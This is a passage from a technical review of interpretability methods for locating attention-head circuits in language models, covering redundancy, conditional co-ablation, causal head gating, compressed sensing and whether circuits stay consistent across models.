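A null result needs a confidence interval for the effect as well as a p-value. For the 50 top-ranked Geneformer heads, the reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.001 to 0.005 for the drop in score, which excludes a loss of more than about 3% of the model's advantage over guessing. A p-value of 0.10 wouldn't show this by itself, because a small, noisy experiment could give the same p-value with an interval wide enough to include a complete loss. Even a result as precise as Geneformer's is uninformative about the heads if the intervention couldn't have affected the score.

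That possibility calls for a positive control, which is an intervention that should lower the score if the experiment works. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could ablate heads with a known role in the name task. Kendiukhov says that the Geneformer study has no decisive positive control, because no existing method is known to recover causal relationships between genes at this scale. A cruder control would still have helped, such as removing all the heads before layer 13 to see whether the score fell towards 0.5. If it didn't, the score would be a poor test of any individual head.

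Supporting a claim of redundancy also requires removing heads together and comparing the effect with that of removing matched sets of other heads. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, jointly removed sparse-autoencoder features, rather than heads, in Geneformer. Removing two related features together had about 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone. For three features, the ratio was 0.59.

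Kendiukhov describes this as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed, but the features more likely act in series, or their effects overlap or reach a limit. If the features could replace one another, removing them together would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This happened in only 7 of the 5,000 cases where the removals affected a later feature. In most groups, removing a third feature also had almost no further effect once the first two were gone, whereas a backup should matter most at that point. The word "redundant" caused the same confusion with the pairs of heads in the sycophancy study.

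In an account of the work, Kendiukhov recommends that any study testing components separately also remove them all together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. This takes only one extra intervention. Across 16 comparisons on scGPT, another single-cell model, the gap was larger than measurement error could explain in 10, and the median lower bound on its size was 72.5% of the total effect. These figures don't include the sign of the gap, which a researcher needs to tell components that substitute for each other from components that work in series.

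## Methods that search for heads acting together

A researcher has to choose which heads to remove before comparing the effect of removing them together with the sum of their separate effects. Even GPT-2 small has far too many subsets of heads to test, so every practical search relies on an assumption about how the heads work together. Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to already know part of the mechanism. Causal head gating relies on gradients to find a good set, and compressed sensing works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add.

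### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation, a four-step method, to find the backups for heads that a researcher has already identified. They call the identified heads the primary set, S.

1. Remove each head outside S in turn from the intact model, and record the effect.
2. Remove all of S together.
3. With S still missing, remove each of the other heads in turn again.
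4. Rank the heads by how much their effects grew between steps 1 and 3.

The score for a head u is

score(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present)

E measures the size of an effect on all the logits, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over the prompts. A change that raises every logit equally therefore adds nothing to E, and changes to the logits of tokens with very low probability add very little.

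Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be invisible without the second round of removals. Suppose a model's output is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary head is present and 0 if it is not, and b does the same for the backup. A third head is idle and doesn't appear in the formula.

| | Nothing else removed | Backup removed | Idle head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
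| Primary removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the primary is present, removing the backup or the idle head has no effect. Gradients don't reveal the backup either, because the slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0. If the backup and the idle head also have the same activation, no score based on measuring them individually in the intact model can tell them apart. Once the primary is removed, removing the backup has an effect of 1 and removing the idle head has an effect of 0.

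A second proof shows that the comparison includes interactions of every order. The damage from removing a set is the sum of all the interactions within it, so subtracting the damage from removing S cancels every term that doesn't involve the head being tested. If S contains A and B, the change in C's effect is

I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C)

If A, B and C are perfect substitutes, only the last term is nonzero, so removing A and B together exposes C.

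When S is GPT-2 small's three name movers, 141 heads remain, so the method takes 2 × 141 + 1 = 283 evaluations in addition to the run of the intact model. Measuring each pairwise interaction separately would take 567 evaluations and would still leave out three-way interactions. A full scan on one GPU took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How well it finds known backups

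Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight documented backup name movers. As in the Geneformer study, they scored it by ROC-AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| How the heads are ranked | Name movers known? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of single removal in the intact model | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
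| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Yes | 0.941 |
| Co-activation with the name movers in the intact model | Yes | 0.93 |

Without the subtraction, heads that are important in both conditions rank above backups, and the AUC falls from 0.941 to 0.758. Even with the subtraction, only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and about six of the top twenty.

Co-activation ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers. It reaches 0.93 without removing anything, which complicates the comparison with the intact-model scores. The result suggests that much of the gain over 0.665 could come from knowing the name movers, which the gradient-based score doesn't use. It doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores computed for each head individually.

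The labels also somewhat favour conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. On Gong and colleagues' alternative list of five backups, which was compiled without removing any heads, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single removal scored 0.444.

The growth might also be a general response to damage. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of effect on the output. With these sets in place of the name movers, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage removing them does.

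They next tested whether the heads the method finds fill the gap in the circuit. They measured the gap by comparing how much the logit difference falls when the name movers are removed from the circuit with how much it falls when they are removed from the whole model. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding the backups. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

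The evidence from other models is more mixed. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as S, then removed them together with ten more heads. Removing the ten that conditional co-ablation picked damaged the model's predictions on repeated sequences 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing a random ten. But in three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, ranking heads by single removal in the intact model found ten whose removal did more damage than the ten from conditional co-ablation. Averaged across model families, the best gradient-based score also did slightly better than conditional co-ablation (6.86 times the random damage, compared with 6.70). The method clearly finds important heads in these models, but the experiment doesn't show that a researcher needs the conditional step to find them.

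### Where does the primary set come from?

A researcher who has removed every head separately and found no effect has no primary set S to start from, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is a separate problem. Trying each head in turn as S amounts to testing every pair, which would take a lot of compute in a large model and would miss any group of three heads that can each fully replace the others.

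The same thing can happen even when the primary head is known. If that head has two perfect backups, either one can do the job alone after the head is removed. Removing just one backup as well therefore has no effect, and both score 0. The method works on GPT-2 small because no single backup completely replaces the name movers.

The primary set doesn't have to be complete. With only one name mover as S, the AUC was still 0.94. Including the wrong heads does more harm than leaving out some of the right ones. Adding one, two, three and four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74. The choice of role also matters, since using the S-inhibition heads as S gave 0.69 and using the induction heads gave 0.36.

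A researcher can also identify a primary head without removing anything. Gong and colleagues found the induction heads in the eight other models from their attention patterns, and the name movers in GPT-2 small stand out by their direct contribution to the logits. These approaches work only for heads that write the answer themselves or have a recognisable attention pattern, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour may have neither clue.

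### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the heads and no hypothesis about which ones matter. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It then uses gradient descent to adjust all the gates at once so that the correct text becomes more probable, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Because there is only one number to learn per head, fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

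Gates for helpful heads should end up near 1 and gates for harmful heads near 0, but the gate of a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore take the fitted gates as a shared starting point and continue the fit twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. The quantity they minimise is

loss = −log P(correct text) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(g)

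where g is a gate and σ⁻¹ is a function that increases with g, with a cap on its extreme values. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0.

| Effect of the head | Gate under pressure to keep heads | Gate under pressure to drop heads |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Hinders | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Makes no difference | Near 1 | Near 0 |

Fitting a gate to each head, with pressure to drop heads, can expose an OR pair. At first either head can be dropped, so one gate closes. The other head is then essential, and its gate stays open. The method labels the surviving head as helpful and the other as irrelevant, although the two are interchangeable. A fit from a different random seed might keep the other head instead. In an AND pair, both gates should stay open in every fit.

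Variation between fits is therefore a possible sign of redundancy, and Nam and colleagues found a lot of it. They ran ten fits for each of three tasks on each of four Llama 3 models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Heads that help in every fit | Heads that help in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

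Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several circuits that are each sufficient for the task and overlap little, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Mathematics seems to allow fewer alternative combinations of heads, since a larger share of heads helps in every fit.

In a typical syntax fit, about 26% of heads count as helpful, averaged across the models. If every fit chose the same heads, both columns would show 26%. If each fit chose its heads at random, they would show about 0% and 95%. The actual figures, 1.4% and 68.5%, are closer to the random case. Many interchangeable circuits would produce this pattern, but so would a noisy fitting procedure. If noise gives a head a 10% chance of being marked helpful in each fit, the head has a 65% chance of being marked at least once in ten fits.

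When Nam and colleagues closed the gates of the heads labelled most helpful one after another, the correct text became less probable, while closing the gates of heads labelled irrelevant made almost no difference. This supports the labels within a single fit, but it doesn't show that different fits found heads that can substitute for each other. A better test would be to remove the heads that two fits label helpful, first each fit's set alone and then both sets together, and apply the sign rule.

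Fits can also vary when heads add to the logits without interacting. In the earlier example, 40 heads each add 0.1 to a logit difference of 4. If every open gate adds a penalty of 0.01 and ends up either fully open or fully closed, closing the first gate raises the prediction loss by only about 0.002, which is less than the penalty it removes. Each further closure raises the loss by more, because the model becomes less certain. The process stops with about 22 gates open, where the logit difference is 2.2 and closing another gate would raise the loss by about 0.01. Since the heads are identical, which 22 remain is a matter of chance, so different fits would keep different heads, as they do for an OR pair.

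Nam and colleagues also developed a contrastive version, which looks for gates that destroy one behaviour while preserving another. This is close to what a researcher with a null result needs, because it searches directly for heads that matter when suppressed together. They used it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to separate two behaviours, learning a task from examples in the prompt and following a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. On the task of making nouns plural, gates fitted to suppress instruction-following reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% when the prompt gave an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it gave examples. Gates fitted to suppress learning from examples were less selective, reducing accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples and from 98% to 21% with an instruction.

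In both versions, closing a gate is zero ablation, so a researcher should repeat the important removals with mean ablation.

### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is a signal-processing technique for recovering a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's entries are zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* applies it to attention heads.

1. Choose a random 1% to 5% of the model's heads, set their outputs to zero, and measure accuracy on the task.
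2. Repeat with 100 to 400 such selections, called masks, and remove each head about equally often.
3. Find the effects x that best explain the measured accuracies y:

 y = baseline + Φx + noise

4. Report the heads with the most negative effects, usually the top five.

Φ is a table of zeros and ones that records which heads each mask removed. With more heads than measurements, many values of x would fit the data equally well. The method therefore uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the effects' absolute values and so sets most of the effects to exactly zero.

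If k of the model's N heads matter and their effects add, then in theory the number of measurements needed should grow only in proportion to k log(N/k), whereas testing each head separately takes N measurements. Results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, show the savings. The last four columns give the percentage loss in performance after removing the five heads that each search picked.

| Search | Evaluations | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
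|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, five rounds | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single removals, one round | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Compressed sensing | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

Compressed sensing needed only a fifth to a tenth as many evaluations as removing heads one at a time. It did about as well on maths and code, much better on swearing and worse on rhyming. The heads were also fairly specific to their task. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing five maths heads lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 60 percentage points and the average on general benchmarks by only 1 point.

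The evaluation counts leave out the evaluations needed to choose the settings. The paper recommends trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three removal rates. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than removing every head once. The method also identifies individual heads less reliably than the damage from removing them together suggests. With 100 masks, it found on average only a third of the five heads that rank highest when heads are removed one at a time. The paper attributes this to the task depending mainly on two heads, whose removal alone lowers performance by 35 points, and little on the other three.

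### Why compressed sensing misses substitutes

The regression treats interactions between heads as noise, but the effect of removing an OR pair, A and B, comes entirely from their interaction. Suppose each mask removes any given head with probability p. The behaviour never fails while A is present, and when A is removed it fails only if B is removed too, which happens with probability p. The average effect being estimated is therefore p for each head in an OR pair. By the same reasoning, it is 1 − p for each head in an AND pair and 0.5 for each head in an additive pair.

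| Share of heads removed | OR pair | AND pair | Additive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The maths search on Llama-3.1-8B used 100 masks, each removing 2% of heads. A given pair of heads had only about a 4% chance of being removed together in any of the masks. The method would therefore almost certainly miss a perfect OR pair, as removing heads one at a time does. Removing more heads at once would help, but would damage the model so much that the effects of individual heads would be hard to see.

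Distributed behaviours cause a different problem. A 2% mask removes on average fewer than one of the 40 additive heads, so accuracy on 100 questions would hardly change, and the Lasso penalty would probably set all 40 effects to zero. The same paper reports a possible example, in which no search method found a small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal greatly lowered the model's score on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

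Sycophancy in Gemma 2 may be another example. Jain and colleagues found that removing the top ten heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing full layers. If these are ratios of KL divergences, the ten heads could account for roughly 13% to 21% of the underlying shift, based on the square roots of those ratios. Even then, a search that returned five or ten heads would miss most of the mechanism.

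In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also use random masks, but they estimate interactions between heads as well as each head's separate effect. They fit a set of decision trees to predict the model's score from the mask, then extract the interactions from the trees. Their masks remove about half of the heads under study, which makes each head in an OR pair as easy to detect as an additive head. To keep the model working, they studied only three layers (96 heads) of Llama-3.1-8B at a time.

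On multiple-choice questions about US history, pruning heads with ProxySPEX left the model more accurate than pruning the same number with Lasso. Interactions between heads accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, which suggests that it is less accurate there to assume the heads' separate effects simply add up. However, Butler and colleagues measured accuracy, so some of these interactions could come from the threshold in that metric.

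ProxySPEX relies on large interactions occurring alongside sizeable effects from smaller groups of the same heads. OR pairs meet this condition when half of the heads are missing. The condition would fail for two heads that each help when the other is absent and hurt equally when it is present, because each head's separate effect averages to zero. The method also needs many evaluations. The head experiments used 5,000 for each group of three layers, so covering all 32 layers would take more than 50,000 and still miss interactions between heads in different layer groups.

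### Where to start after a null result

The table compares the three main methods on an OR pair and on the 40 additive heads.

| Method | Requirement | OR pair | 40 heads adding 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | At least one known head | Finds the second head if given the first | Gives every head a score of 0 |
| Causal head gating | Gradients and repeated fits | Keeps one head in each fit | Keeps an arbitrary subset |
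| Compressed sensing | A few strong heads with additive effects | Almost always misses both | Probably finds none |

Conditional co-ablation gives the additive heads a score of 0 because their effects on the logits are the same whether or not other heads are present. Compressed sensing is a good way to avoid testing every head of a large model. But it offers little to a researcher who has already tested every head and found nothing, because its sparse masks mostly repeat the same test with more noise.

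Causal head gating is the best starting point in that situation. The researcher doesn't need to know a relevant head beforehand, and because the method pushes to drop heads, it tests the model with many of them missing at once. If a head's gate stays open after a fit, the researcher can close it and leave the other gates unchanged. A large drop in performance would show that the head matters when its possible substitutes are gone, and would make it a candidate for the primary set in conditional co-ablation.

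Neither Nam and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues tested this combination, but the OR example suggests how it would work. If a fit keeps A, conditional co-ablation with A as the primary set will find B. If a third head, C, is also sufficient on its own, the first scan will find nothing. The researcher can then exclude A, fit the gates again, and add the next surviving head, say B, to the primary set. The next scan, with A and B both removed, will find C.

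## Comparisons across models: is there one circuit to find?

One search for a circuit doesn't show whether a second search of the same model would find the same heads, or whether the same search would find similar heads in another model. If circuits vary a great deal, a null result may only mean that the researcher removed heads that matter in another model.

### How many heads carry out induction?

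Induction is convenient for comparing models because most transformers learn it and researchers can recognise induction heads by where they attend. Xu, who ran the code-word experiment on small models, also tested Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Each of Xu's 2,000 prompts is a string of random tokens that contains a pair A B and ends with a second A, so the right continuation is B. Xu zeroed several sets of heads.

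| Heads removed | Number | Accuracy | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7% | |
| Heads with the most varied output | 6 | 2.1% | 43% |
| Heads with induction as their main or second pattern | 3 | 0.85% | 77% |
| Heads attending to B at least 100 times more than chance | 8 | 0.10% | 97% |
| Heads attending to B at least 50 times more than chance | 11 | 0.0% | 100% |

Removing three well-chosen heads did more damage than removing six picked with a general measure. Xu concludes that this model distributes induction across 11 heads. That claim is a little strong, because removing L11H14 alone cuts accuracy by about half. Removing eight heads leaves only 2 of the original 74 correct answers, so the test can barely measure what the last three contribute. Xu also reports no matched control for this model.

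Pythia-1B's low baseline accuracy, 4.05%, is also a poor guide to how well its induction heads work. Removing one random set of heads from the same layers as the induction heads raised accuracy to 36.05%. Eight more random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu could not find the reason.

Wang's communication map comes with a more robust test. Each prompt is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the score is the fall in prediction loss from the first block to the second. In GPT-2 small the loss falls from 12.61 to 0.21, which leaves plenty of room for an ablation to lower the score. For each model, Wang picked the five heads with the clearest induction attention, and used the weights to find the community of connected heads that contains most of them. The table gives the percentage by which mean ablation reduced the score.

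| Model | Size of community | Five induction heads | Rest of community | Whole community | Random sets of the community's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
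| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

(The random sets contain only heads from outside the community.)

Removing the five clearest heads destroys between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability, depending on the model. The highest figure is unreliable because it comes from GPT-Neo, where removing random sets of heads also does great damage, and Wang sets that model aside. The random control sets are as large as the whole community, so they don't show what removing five random heads would do. Only GPT-2 small has a five-head control, and removing five random heads there typically destroyed 0.5% of the ability.

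Wang treats the low figures for GPT-2 medium and large as extreme cases of compensation. They could also be low because larger models have more heads. Five heads are a much smaller share of GPT-2 large's 720 than of GPT-2 small's 144, and if a large model has dozens of induction heads, removing five leaves most of them intact. GPT-2 medium does show some substitution. Its five heads account for 4.7% of the score when the rest of the community is in place, and for 18.0% when the rest has been removed (93.4 − 75.4). This subtraction can't show whether the same happens in GPT-2 large, because removing the rest of the community already eliminates the whole score.

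The clearest example of substitution is in GPT-2 small, among the heads that feed the induction heads. L4H11 is the previous-token head with the strongest connection to every induction head, yet removing it alone lowers the score by only 1.9%, which would suggest it is unimportant. Removing the other 24 community heads that aren't induction heads lowers the score by 13.5%. Removing all 25 lowers it by 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the two separate effects. A plausible explanation is that some of the 24 can also pass on information about the previous token, so the induction heads keep working until both sources are gone.

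### Grouped-query attention

The models above all give each head its own query, key and value matrices. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the values determine what information it collects there. In grouped-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, so the model has less to store while it generates text. Most recent models work this way. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 138 models, 96 of which use grouped-query attention or a close relative.

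Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of each model's performance.

| Model | Choosing the right name | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
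| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper gives both figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task to begin with.)

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does. But the two columns of models use different units, so their results, which look enormously different, aren't directly comparable. Removing a "head" from a Qwen model seems to mean zeroing values shared by a group of heads, which disables the whole group. The paper's list of top heads for facts supports this reading. Heads 7, 6 and 0 of their respective layers are each the first in their group, as we would expect if all the heads in a group had the same score.

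A group contains six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models. Six removals from Qwen2.5-1.5B may disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-1.4B. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the counts are up to 42 for Qwen and 28 for Pythia. On the name task, one Qwen removal disables six or seven heads, while the Pythia models fail after losing two to five. When removals are counted in heads, grouped-query attention has no clear advantage on either task.

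The difference in recalling facts is too large to explain this way. But in the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both names and facts are in the first attention layer, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule this out. In Xu's (2026) *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removing five random heads from the first layer of the OLMo 1B model lowered accuracy on continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, by an average of 57.5 percentage points. Before calling the Qwen heads a bottleneck for facts, we would want to know how removing them affects performance on ordinary text, and how removing other heads in the same layer affects fact recall.

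The Pythia count for facts is also odd. Pythia-160M lost 80% of its performance only after 135 of its 144 heads were ablated, which suggests that the heads contribute little to this task and the MLPs contribute most.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Isolating the effect of attention would require training two models that are otherwise identical. Llama-3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, may be a counterexample. When Nam and colleagues repeatedly fitted gates to its heads for a syntax task, the fits agreed on very few heads. A concentrated circuit would probably have produced more agreement, though their method and task were different.

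### Are larger models harder to localise?

The Pythia figures give little support to researchers' common expectation that larger models spread each behaviour over more components, and Venkatesh argued against it. The counts for the name task (5, 2 and 3) show no trend. The count for induction rises between the two larger models, from 22 of 384 heads to 28 of 1,024, but the share of heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%.

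In Wang's results, the effect of removing five induction heads shrinks with model size much more in GPT-2 than in Pythia. It falls from 60.8% to 3.6% as the GPT-2 models grow, but only from 60.0% to 41.3% between Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, although the larger Pythia model has seven times as many heads.

Some of the confusion arises because "larger" usually means more parameters, while head count is the more relevant measure of size for ablation. The number of heads determines how many tests a search needs and how small any one head's contribution can be. At the same threshold, Xu found 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M and 3 in Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, a third as many as Pythia-410M, so the result fits the expectation if size is measured in heads. These studies show no consistent trend, and none tested a model above 7 billion parameters.

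### One task, three models

Even if two models concentrate a task in equally few heads, the heads may do different things. In the cross-model study, Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three choose the right name over the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu selected heads by the attention patterns known from GPT-2 small, replaced their outputs with averages, and recorded the change in how often the right name was the top prediction.

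| Model | Intact accuracy | Previous-token | Induction | Name mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

(Changes are in percentage points.)

A different group matters most in each model. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers alone improves the model. But removing the S-inhibition heads lowers accuracy by 33 points, and removing both groups lowers it by 53, so the name movers contribute 20 points once the S-inhibition heads are gone. Someone who knew only the GPT-2 circuit and removed only the name movers might conclude that Pythia 1B doesn't use them.

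These late heads and the previous-token heads look more like two stages of one process than parallel routes, although Xu interprets the late heads as redundant. Removing the previous-token heads alone lowers the score by 82 points, and removing the late heads alone lowers it by 53, so neither group can replace the other.

Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE had zero effect on accuracy, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy didn't change because the correct name usually still had the higher logit. The results were similar in OLMo 1B on a task that requires a year later than a given one. Removing the heads that attend to the starting year lowered the logit difference by 1.98 but accuracy by only 0.6 points.

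Xu also tested sequences and a task in which the model must remember who lives in which city. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of four tasks and three models have both the same leading group of heads and the same effect size. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because two measured effects will rarely be equal. Previous-token heads are the leading group in five of the 12 combinations. On the city task, removing them lowers accuracy by 32 of 79 points in OLMo and 38 of 91 points in OLMoE, or about 41% in both.

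Models from the same family may be more alike. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It found that the algorithm stayed stable while the components carrying it out changed. It is therefore reasonable to use a circuit from one model to form hypotheses about another in the same family, but the head numbers won't transfer. Across families, even the kind of head may differ.

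### How two circuits in one model can both be right

A single model can also have several circuits that pass the same tests. Suppose a behaviour requires a component P and either A or B. The set {P, A} reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated, and so does {P, B}. Each set is also necessary, because removing it removes P. Both are therefore faithful circuits by the usual tests, although they share only P.

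The overlap can shrink much further. Suppose the behaviour requires P and ten other steps, and either of two interchangeable components can perform each of those ten steps. This gives 2^10 = 1,024 minimal circuits. Two circuits that use different components at all ten steps share only P, 1 of the 21 components, yet both are perfectly faithful. Only the completeness test would show that each circuit is missing components.

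In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token that had followed the same five-token sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers ran ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, 75 times with different sets of tokens, some rare and some common. In the models with 160 million parameters or more, every circuit kept at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy.

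In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches that used tokens of similar frequency. Yet a circuit found in one search worked as well on another search's prompts as on its own, with accuracy between 99% and 102% of the original across the five models. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others, so these models can't have a complete spare circuit. The alternative circuits must share something essential, like P in the example.

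The connections that differ between the circuits for rare and common words improve accuracy on words of any frequency, so they don't show that each circuit is specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with the connections that every condition shared and adding those found for only one band of frequencies. In Pythia-1.4B, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. The method can detect specialisation. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the same procedure found different circuits for the two rules.

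Interchangeable components in the model could cause the variation between searches, but so could an unstable search. Small differences between prompts will push connections near ACDC's cutoff above or below it. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute much of the variation to this kind of noise. Keeping only the connections that most searches select raised accuracy by about 5 points, so running a search several times is worthwhile even if the aim is a single circuit.

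This is a question of identifiability, or whether the evidence could ever single out one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that answered this question for networks small enough to check completely. Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the field's criteria. They found many circuits with no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

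Stricter tests can still eliminate candidate circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024), among others, for finding that many published circuits fail when tested for both sufficiency and necessity. But the circuits {P, A} and {P, B} would both pass such a test. When a model contains real alternatives, the accurate description is the whole set, "P, and either A or B", rather than the one circuit the search returned.

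### Is the head the right unit?

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlap between circuits by counting connections, but their circuits look much more alike if we count heads instead. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern belonged to the core that every condition shared, and the circuits differed mostly in the connections around these heads. That is reassuring for head ablation, which removes all of a head's connections at once.

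Counting whole heads can also make a circuit look better than it is. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all conditions reach an accuracy of only about 0.12 alone. If the test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the set, accuracy rises by 0.85 to nearly its maximum. Most of that performance comes from connections the search had discarded.

A head can also have more than one function. L11H14, the head whose removal halved Pythia-410M's induction accuracy, attends mainly to the first token, at 287 times chance, and to the induction target at 124 times chance. A researcher who labels heads by their strongest attention pattern won't label this one an induction head. If removing it damages some other behaviour, the damage could come from losing either function.

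On the city task, Xu selected and removed five heads in Pythia 1B that attend to the right city, and accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, which Xu suggests interferes with the task. In OLMo 1B, all five selected heads attend mainly to the first token, but removing them one at a time had mixed effects. Three removals lowered accuracy by 17, 10 and 6 points, one raised it by 13, and one barely changed it. Removing a slightly different group could have had no net effect, even if the group contained both helpful and harmful heads.

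Smaller units avoid some of this mixing, but they make the problem of distribution worse. Wang ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights connect to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 destroyed 0.6% of the model's ability to copy, and removing the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size. The ranking clearly found relevant neurons, but a researcher who removed them individually would have found nothing. (Induction depends mostly on heads, so neurons may be a better unit for behaviours that MLPs produce.)

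Wang also tried deleting directions in the residual stream, which cut across every component. In each of six models, Wang used the weights to choose two directions that carry information about position and that many heads read from or write to. Deleting them throughout the model destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying ability, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. In Pythia-6.9B, the two directions are 0.05% of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

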